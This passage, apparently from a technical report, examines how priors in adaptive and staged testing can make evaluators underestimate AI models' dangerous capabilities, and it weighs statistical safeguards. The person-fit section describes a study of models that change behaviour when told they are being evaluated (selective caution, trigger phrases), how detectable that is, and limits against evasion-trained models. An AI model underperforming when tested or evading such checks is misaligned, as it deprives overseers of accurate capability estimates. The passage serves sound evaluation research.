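Developers describe their thresholds in words rather than as points on an ability scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones. OpenAI defines its Critical cyber threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

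To use an adaptive test for such a decision, an evaluator would first have to decide which value of θ corresponds to the description. If the evaluator set that value half a point too high, they could fail to notice that a model had reached the threshold, even if its score of 2.5 was accurate.

The system card for Sonnet 5 lists five automated evaluations of chemical and biological risk, including virology questions with images, multi-step virology tasks and a test of designing RNA sequences. It does not describe any of them as adaptive, meaning that each item is chosen based on earlier answers. OpenAI also based its decision about Astra on benchmarks and expert judgement. Other developers and government evaluators may use different methods.

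Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, proposes adaptive testing for safety. Evaluators would build a bank of attacks, calibrate it on a reference group of models, and test each new model with 30 to 50 attacks chosen by Fisher information. The chapter estimates that this would reduce the number of attacks needed by a half to two-thirds. But the method is meant to measure how well a model resists attacks, not what it could do for an attacker. On that scale a high θ is the safe result, so a prior centred too high would make a poorly defended model look more robust than it is.

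Anthropic's prior expectations about a model affect which kinds of test it gets. The company's usual evidence includes automated evaluations, attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model. According to the system card, Anthropic may omit costly work such as uplift trials for models that "do not push the capability frontier".

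Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, was such a model. Anthropic gave it only automated tests for chemical and biological risk, without expert sessions or uplift trials. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8, an earlier model it had judged to be below the CB-2 threshold, and concluded that Sonnet 5 was below the threshold too.

Anthropic made similar comparisons later in the year:

- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 notes that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.
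- For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 was below the higher thresholds and that Sonnet 5.5 was not more capable than its most advanced models. On the company's general capability index, the two models scored 167.93 and 169.12.
- Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, got only automated tests for its ability to help make known weapons, because it was "not at the frontier".

The exemption for models behind the frontier would not cover every release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the model as advancing the frontier.

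Judgements of capability also affect how much outside scrutiny a model receives. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish a risk analysis for any model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that version 3.0 requires independent review of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" and the company has significantly redacted the report. Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July.

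In these examples, Anthropic decides whether to run the expensive tests by comparing the new model with earlier ones. It does not describe a fixed rule that a model must pass the cheap tests first. An evaluator who used such a rule would miss any dangerous model that either stage missed. If the cheap tests caught 80% of dangerous models and the expensive tests caught 95% of those, the whole procedure would catch 76%.

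### Staged testing as an informal prior

A belief that a model is weak affects staged testing much as a low prior affects an adaptive test. It leads the evaluator to choose tests that suit a weaker model and to stop before collecting the evidence most likely to show that the belief is wrong.

The belief can be right about general ability but wrong about one skill. Suppose general and biology ability again have a correlation of 0.8, and the remaining differences between models are independent. A model whose general ability is half a standard deviation below another's is then better at biology about 32% of the time, or 3% if the gap is two standard deviations. Shared training data would probably make such reversals less common among one developer's models.

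Haiku 5.5 is a small real example. Anthropic found it less capable than Opus 5 on most tests and well below Mythos 5.1 in its estimated ability to help develop new biological weapons. But it did better than both at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, which was one part of one test. It struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, and it also struggled with longer research tasks. Anthropic kept it below CB-2 and released it with the narrower of the two sets of safeguards. The results are evidence of uneven skills, not of a missed threshold. The RNA result came from one of the automated tests, which Anthropic ran even though it expected the model to be weaker.

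The analogy with a prior is limited because an adaptive test uses a formula that pulls the score towards the prior mean, and Anthropic's comparisons do not. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic also reported the highest result among several snapshots, including a version without safeguards. Choosing the highest result tends to raise the reported score. If three snapshots had equal ability and independent random errors, the highest score would on average be about 0.85 standard deviations of that error above the true value.

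A comparison between two models can also be sound without assuming anything about the population of models. If a new model is weaker than an older one in every relevant skill, and the older one is below a threshold, the new one is below it too. But the conclusion depends on both judgements being correct, so if Anthropic had underestimated Opus 5.5, it could have repeated the error for Sonnet 5.5.

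Anthropic says it is hard to know with full confidence whether Sonnet 5 reaches CB-1, but it treats the model as if it does and applies matching protections, so an ability estimate that is somewhat too low would change little for that threshold. An error about the higher threshold could matter more, because Anthropic does not treat these models as having reached it.

In an adaptive test with a suitable item bank, more answers can outweigh a wrong prior, but an evaluator who skips an uplift trial because the model seems weak won't have that trial's results to correct a mistaken estimate.

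None of the cases described here shows a developer missing a dangerous capability because of a prior, formal or informal. Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low in August 2026, after incidents during cybersecurity testing made it less certain. That change concerned the risk that models act in unintended ways, not an underestimate of what they can do. A miss caused by staged testing would be hard to document because the evaluator would have skipped the tests most likely to reveal it.

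## Safeguards and what they cost

A tester can guard against a wrong prior before the test, while choosing items, and after the last answer. Most safeguards correct only one fault, so a tester usually needs more than one.

### Preparing the test

The easiest safeguard is a wider prior. It reduces bias in the scores of models far from the prior mean, and in simulations ability estimates usually recovered faster with a wider prior than with a narrow, wrong one. But it makes scores for ordinary models noisier.

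A heavy-tailed prior avoids much of this cost, because it pulls hardest on moderate scores and more weakly on extreme ones. One example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. In the scoring equation for the posterior mode, a standard normal prior contributes a pull of θ̂, and this t distribution contributes

4θ̂ / (3 + θ̂²)

The normal prior and the t distribution both have a pull of 1 at a score of 1, but at a score of 3 the normal prior's pull is 3 and the t distribution's is 1. A model that passes five of ten items, each with difficulty 3 and discrimination 1, therefore scores 2.56 with the t distribution and 2.10 with the normal prior.

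A mixture prior suits a tester who suspects that some models belong to a stronger group. Suppose the tester gives 90% of the probability to a standard normal distribution and 10% to one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. After the same five passes, the probability that the model belongs to the stronger group rises from 10% to about 71%, and the posterior mean is 2.7, compared with 2.1 under the standard normal prior alone. A model that passes five of ten items of difficulty 0 has a 0.5% chance of belonging to the stronger group, so the mixture prior hardly changes its score.

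The tester has to choose where to put the stronger group and how large to make it. The posterior can also have two peaks after a few answers, and its highest point may jump between them. The posterior mean is a safer score in that case.

The tester can also vary the starting point, as Wang and Vispoel did with their three ability groups. A tester could use public benchmark results to sort AI models into groups with prior means of 0, 1.5 and 3. A correctly sorted model with an ability between 0 and 3 would then be at most 0.75 from its prior mean, and its bias after ten well-matched items would be at most about 0.21. If the tester put a model of ability 3 in the middle group by mistake, the bias would be −0.43.

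These figures assume that the group also determines the prior used for scoring. If it determines only the first item, the benefit is much smaller, as Matteucci and Veldkamp found in their five-item tests. But giving each group its own scoring prior can put two models in the wrong order. A tester who sorts models by their first few answers must not count those answers again in the score, because that would use the same evidence twice.

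None of these priors helps if the bank has no items hard enough to measure the model, so the tester needs some items that no current model can pass. If repeated attempts at an item all fail, the tester can keep it in the bank without a difficulty value, leave it out of the score, and investigate any later pass.

As models improve, the tester has to recalibrate the bank, and this can move a capability threshold by accident. In the earlier example, where the new models' average and standard deviation were both 1.5 on the old scale, a threshold of 2 becomes 0.33 on the new scale. A tester who kept the number 2 would raise the threshold to 4.5 in the old units.

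To prevent this, the tester can keep a set of anchor items in both calibrations and convert between the scales:

old value = A × new value + B

A is the standard deviation of the anchor items' old difficulties divided by the standard deviation of their new difficulties. B is their average old difficulty minus A times their average new difficulty. In the example, both A and B are 1.5. Anchor items have to stay in use for years, which gives them more time to leak into training data.

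Sloman and colleagues recommend trying an adaptive experiment on several simulated populations before running it. Someone testing AI models could simulate populations of models with average abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, give them all the planned test with the planned prior, and count how many dangerous models it misses. This takes only computing time. But if the simulation uses the item bank's parameters, it will not reveal errors in those parameters.

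### Choosing the items

A tester can give every model a few hard items, whatever its earlier answers. Suppose each model gets five items of difficulty 3 and discrimination 1, and the tester investigates any model that passes at least two. A model of ability 3 passes at least two 81% of the time, one of ability 2 about 41%, and one of ability 0 about 2%. The rule doesn't use a prior, and it can reveal a strong model that failed its first few items.

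However, these items are nearly wasted on most models. Guessing also weakens the rule. If the items are four-option multiple-choice questions, a model of ability 0 passes at least two of them about 44% of the time, so the tester would need a higher cutoff or written answers.

When the only question is whether a model has reached a threshold, the tester can choose items near that threshold instead of near the current estimate. A wrong prior then has no effect on which items the model receives. With a threshold of 2 and items of discrimination 1, an item of difficulty 2 provides 94% of the maximum information about a model of ability 2.5 and 79% about a model of ability 3. It provides only 42% about a model of ability 0, but deciding that this model is below the threshold does not require a precise score. With discrimination 2, the share for a model of ability 3 falls to 42%, so the test would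 lose more of the available precision in measuring how far the model is above the threshold.

Adding some randomly chosen items gives the tester evidence that does not depend on predictions from the prior. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* tests a rule that makes every choice partly random. The rule selects each item with probability proportional to exp(−h), where h is the expected entropy of the posterior after the answer, so more informative items are more likely to be chosen.

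In the paper's simulations, the random rule reduced accuracy slightly in short tests and hardly at all in longer ones. It also used far more of the item bank. On a 120-item questionnaire, the Fisher rule used only eight different items across 100 simulated five-item tests at a given ability level. On questionnaires of 22, 40 and 50 items, the random rule used every item. Using more of the bank matters for AI tests because a model may have seen frequently used items in training.

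But the rule is close to pure random choice when items are scored as pass or fail. The best item in the earlier table had an expected information gain of 0.333 bits, or 0.23 in the natural-logarithm units of this formula, so the rule would select it only about 1.26 times as often as an item with an expected gain of zero. That does little harm in a small questionnaire with suitable questions. But in a bank whose difficulties follow a standard normal distribution, a randomly chosen item of discrimination 1 provides only about a quarter as much information about a model of ability 3 as a well-matched one. A tester who can give only a few items would do better to choose a fixed share of them at random and the rest adaptively.

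Using part of the test to estimate other unknowns can help when the tester must choose between explanations, such as weakness and deliberate underperformance. Sloman and colleagues describe an 80-trial experiment on how people value delayed rewards, in which the first three quarters of the trials were used to estimate each person's parameters and the rest to tell competing theories apart. They also tried a rule meant to balance the two aims automatically, but it gave no consistent advantage in their memory simulations.

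### Selection rules for uncertain priors

Some selection rules are designed to work under a range of priors. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) illustrates the idea with two blood tests for a disease. The first almost never misses a case but gives a false positive for half of healthy patients. The second is wrong about 18% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease. If the doctor thinks the patient has a 50% chance of having the disease, both tests have the same expected information gain. But if the true chance is lower, the first test is less informative than the second. A cautious doctor would choose the second because its usefulness depends less on the initial guess.

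To apply this to experiments in general, Go and Isaac consider every prior whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original is at most ε. They choose the experiment whose expected information gain is highest under the least favourable of these priors. Searching all the priors directly would be too slow, so they approximate the search by reusing the samples from an ordinary calculation and solving one extra equation in one unknown. In a simulated study of consumer preferences with ε = 0.2, the robust and ordinary rules led to different experiments.

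Setting ε = 0.2 allows only a small error in an ability prior. Shifting a standard normal prior by m gives a divergence of m²/2, so ε = 0.2 covers a shift of about 0.63. A shift of 2 would require ε = 2. The approximation is unreliable at that value, because Go and Isaac guarantee only that its error is at most ε, and a pass-or-fail answer provides at most 0.69 nats of information. They also doubt that an experimenter could usually determine the right ε in advance. Their rule changes only the choice of items, so the prior still affects the score.

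*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* extends the worst case to errors in the response model. The resulting method changes the scoring too. It raises the probability of the answers to a power α between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior:

posterior ∝ prior × (probability of the answers)^α

With α = 0.5, ten answers count as five. This protects against unreliable answers, but it increases the influence of a wrong prior. For a model of ability 3 and a standard normal prior, the bias after ten well-matched items would grow from −0.86 to −1.33.

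One of the paper's simulations compares two versions of a product with different response rates. The true rates came from the assumed prior, but the results varied more than the response model allowed. With α at about 0.12, the typical error fell from 0.106 to 0.071. This is evidence for the method when the answers are noisier than expected and the prior is right. A tester who suspects that the prior is too low has the opposite problem, in which the response model is right and the prior is wrong.

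Barlas and colleagues also reduce the weight of suspect data. They report that their method performs about as well as the standard one when the statistical model is right and tends to do better when it is wrong. Such methods could help with unreliable graders or wrong answer keys, but the tester should combine them with a wide prior.

A minimum test length is simpler to apply. To keep the bias below B when the true ability may be a distance d from the prior mean, the tester needs at least

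n = 4 (d/B − 1) / σ₀²

well-matched items of discrimination 1. For d = 3 and B = 0.3, that is 36 items with a prior standard deviation of 1, or nine with a standard deviation of 2. A real test needs more, because its first items are too easy for a strong model.

### Scoring without the prior

A tester can use the prior to choose items and then score all the responses by maximum likelihood. This removes the shrinkage toward the prior mean but not the effects of poorly chosen items.

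For example, a model of ability 3 might take ten items of discrimination 1. Under the standard normal prior, the items start at difficulty 0 and reach about 2.4 if the model keeps passing. With a prior standard deviation of 2, the first four items have difficulties of about 0, 1.0, 1.8 and 2.5, and the tester can give the remaining six at about 3. The table gives approximate results for the final score, treating each set of items as fixed.

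| Prior standard deviation for choosing items | Scoring method | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posterior mode, same prior | −1.08 | 0.38 | 1.14 |
| 2 | Posterior mode, same prior | −0.32 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 1 | Maximum likelihood | About 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Maximum likelihood | About 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The default prior gives the smallest standard error but the largest total error. Likelihood scoring removes the bias from the prior, but the score is noisy because many of the items were too easy. The wide prior chooses better items, and total error is then almost the same whether or not the prior is used in scoring. For a threshold decision, the unbiased score is preferable if missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

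Maximum likelihood still gives no finite score to a model that passes every item. For a model of ability 3, this happens in about 12% of sessions with the easier set of items and fewer than 1% with the harder set.

Weighted likelihood, a variant of maximum likelihood that corrects for small-sample bias, always gives a finite score. If all the items have the same difficulty and discrimination, the correction is equivalent to adding half a pass and half a fail to the record. A model that passes ten out of ten items of difficulty 3 and discrimination 1 then scores about 6.0. The correction largely determines this number, so the tester should take it as a sign that the model needs harder items.

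The reported standard error can be too small under either method. In Wang and Vispoel's simulations, the usual standard errors for maximum likelihood were too small, while those based on the posterior were accurate. But the posterior is accurate only if the prior suits the models being tested. In the first row of the table, the tester would report a standard error of about 0.57 for a score that is typically off by 1.14.

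A tester who wants to know a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark can avoid both the ability scale and its prior. The weighted estimator of Zhang and colleagues starts from the plain accuracy on n randomly chosen items out of N. A regression then uses the results of earlier models on each item to predict how the new model would do on it. The final estimate is

accuracy on the sample + ((N − n)/N) × (predicted accuracy on the unasked items − predicted accuracy on the sample)

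Suppose a model passes 60% of 50 items drawn from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts 65% on those 50 items and 55% on the rest, which suggests the sample was unusually easy. The estimate is then 0.60 + 0.95 × (0.55 − 0.65), or about 50.5%.

Bad predictions make this estimator noisier but do not bias it much, because their errors on the sample and on the unasked items tend to cancel. On models stronger than the earlier ones, it beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks, but the gains were modest:

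| Items | Error of the plain average (percentage points) | Error of the weighted estimator (percentage points) | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 12.6% |
| 100 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 10.7% |
| 200 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3% |

Doubling a random sample from 50 to 100 items reduces the error by about a third, which is more than the weighted estimator achieves with 50 items. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, the estimator with 50 items was more accurate on average than the plain mean of 100, but less accurate for the models least like the earlier ones. A new frontier model may well be one of these. The estimator also relies on random sampling, so the tester can't simply apply it to items chosen adaptively.

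### Comparing scores under several priors

After the test, the tester can score the same answers under several priors. The table shows the scores for a hypothetical model that passes seven of ten items with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1, and for one that passes 28 of 40 such items.

| Prior used for scoring | Score after 10 items | Score after 40 items |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.05 | 2.00 |
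| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2.00 | 2.56 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 2.56 | 2.77 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| None (maximum likelihood) | 2.85 | 2.85 |

With a threshold of 2.3, the decision after ten items depends on the prior, so the tester should report the whole range of estimates and give the model more items. After 40 items, the estimate is still below the threshold only under the narrow prior.

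Re-scoring the same answers under different priors requires no extra answers from the model, but it shows only how the prior affects the score. It doesn't account for the different items the model might have received under another prior. If the difficulties in the item bank are wrong, all the scores may agree and still be too low. The tester should also choose the priors before seeing the answers, because otherwise it would be easy to pick one that gives a convenient result.

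A related check asks whether the answers were surprising under the prior. The tester can calculate

z = (θ̂ − μ₀) / √(σ₀² + 1/I)

where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood score, μ₀ and σ₀ are the prior's mean and standard deviation, and I is the information in the answers. After ten well-matched items, a model of ability 3 has an average z of about 2.5 under a standard normal prior. Calculated exactly, the prior gives less than a 1% chance of five or more passes on ten items of difficulty 3.

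The check often misses smaller errors in the prior. With a cutoff of 2, it flags a model of ability 2 in only about 28% of sessions, although the prior makes that model's score 0.57 too low on average. A single flag could also come from a correct prior and an unusually able model. If several new models in a row have high values of z, the tester has good reason to think the prior is out of date.

### Person-fit checks

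A person-fit check tests whether a model's answers make sense together. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has a suspicious record, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a standard measure called l_z, which compares the probability of the observed answers with what the response curves predict for a model with the estimated ability. Under the two-parameter curve it equals

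l_z = Σ (xⱼ − Pⱼ) aⱼ (θ̂ − bⱼ) / √( Σ Pⱼ (1 − Pⱼ) aⱼ² (θ̂ − bⱼ)² )

where xⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and Pⱼ is the predicted chance of a pass at the estimated ability. Failing an easy item or passing a hard one lowers l_z.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect models that behaved differently because they were being tested. They used 196 items from the refusal benchmark HarmBench and a system prompt that told each model it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, the model was to be cautious on every item, only in its weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The prompt came in three versions, including one that gave the model an incentive. They set the cutoff for l_z at −0.87, which flagged 10% of 171 models running normally.

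| Where the model changed its behaviour | Runs flagged | Range across the three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 97% | 90% to 100% |
| Every item | 35% | 18% to 70% |

When a model changes its behaviour on only some items, its answers become inconsistent, and l_z detects this. A model that changes its behaviour on every item looks much like an ordinary model with a different ability. To detect such models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the ability estimate from a 40-item test with the same model's earlier estimate. This flagged 84% of the runs in which the model changed its behaviour on every item. Together, the two checks flagged 94% to 97% of runs of each kind.

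The percentages are uncertain because each combination of prompt and behaviour had only ten or eleven runs. The models were also following simple instructions, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not show that the checks would work on a model trained to evade them. On HarmBench, the prompt made models look safer by getting them to refuse more, whereas a model that hides a dangerous capability has to give wrong answers. Comparing a score with an earlier one also requires a trustworthy earlier test, which a new model may not have.

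Person-fit checks do not reveal a wrong prior. In the earlier example of ten passes in a row, a model of ability 3 scored only 2.54 under the standard normal prior. Its l_z is about +1.4, far above the cutoff, because passing every item is the most likely result at that score under the item curves. The check for surprise under the prior does better here, because that prior gives this record only about a one in 900 chance.

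An adaptive test also makes person-fit checks less sensitive. An item whose difficulty equals the estimated ability contributes nothing to the formula, since a pass and a fail are equally likely. The tester learns about consistency only from items that are clearly too easy or too hard for the model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not have this problem because they ran the check on all 196 items, and a 100-item version gave similar results. In a short adaptive test, the tester would need to add some items well above or below the estimated ability, and the random or fixed hard items could serve this purpose.

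### When to run the full test

If items are cheap to run and a miss would have serious consequences, the tester may not need an adaptive test. On WMDP (Bio), for example, the adaptive test skipped 1,195 multiple-choice questions that would have cost little to run. Running the full set also gives the prior little influence on the ability estimate. Even if each item carried only a tenth of the information of a well-matched item with discrimination 1, all 1,273 together would reduce the bias for a model of ability 3 to about −0.09.

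The tester can compare the costs directly. The full test is worth running when

extra chance of a miss with the short test × cost of a miss > money saved by the short test

If the short test saves $2,000 and raises the chance of a miss by one percentage point, the full test is worth its price whenever a miss would cost more than $200,000. For a company deciding whether to release a model with dangerous biology knowledge, a miss would easily cost more than that. The extra chance of a miss is harder to estimate, since it depends on how wrong the prior might be.

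This argument is weaker for agent tasks, which are slow and expensive. Evaluators with only a few days of access to a model may not have time to run every task, whatever their budget. They must then select some, and even selecting by hand relies on a guess about what the model can do. Running the full test also doesn't solve the problems of missing hard items, poor software or deliberate underperformance.

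A tester could run a short test on every model and the full test only on those that might be dangerous. One possible rule is to run the full test unless the score is more than two posterior standard deviations below the threshold. The tester should apply this rule under the widest plausible prior. In the earlier example, the model's ability was 2.5 and the threshold was 2. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the score after ten items was 0.96, low enough that a tester following the rule would skip the full test. With a prior standard deviation of 2, the score was 2.27, and the model would get the full test.

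This rule requires a lot of extra testing under the wider prior. The posterior standard deviation after ten items is 0.60, so any model that scores above 0.8 gets the full test. That includes about half of the models with a true ability of 0.9, which is well below the threshold.
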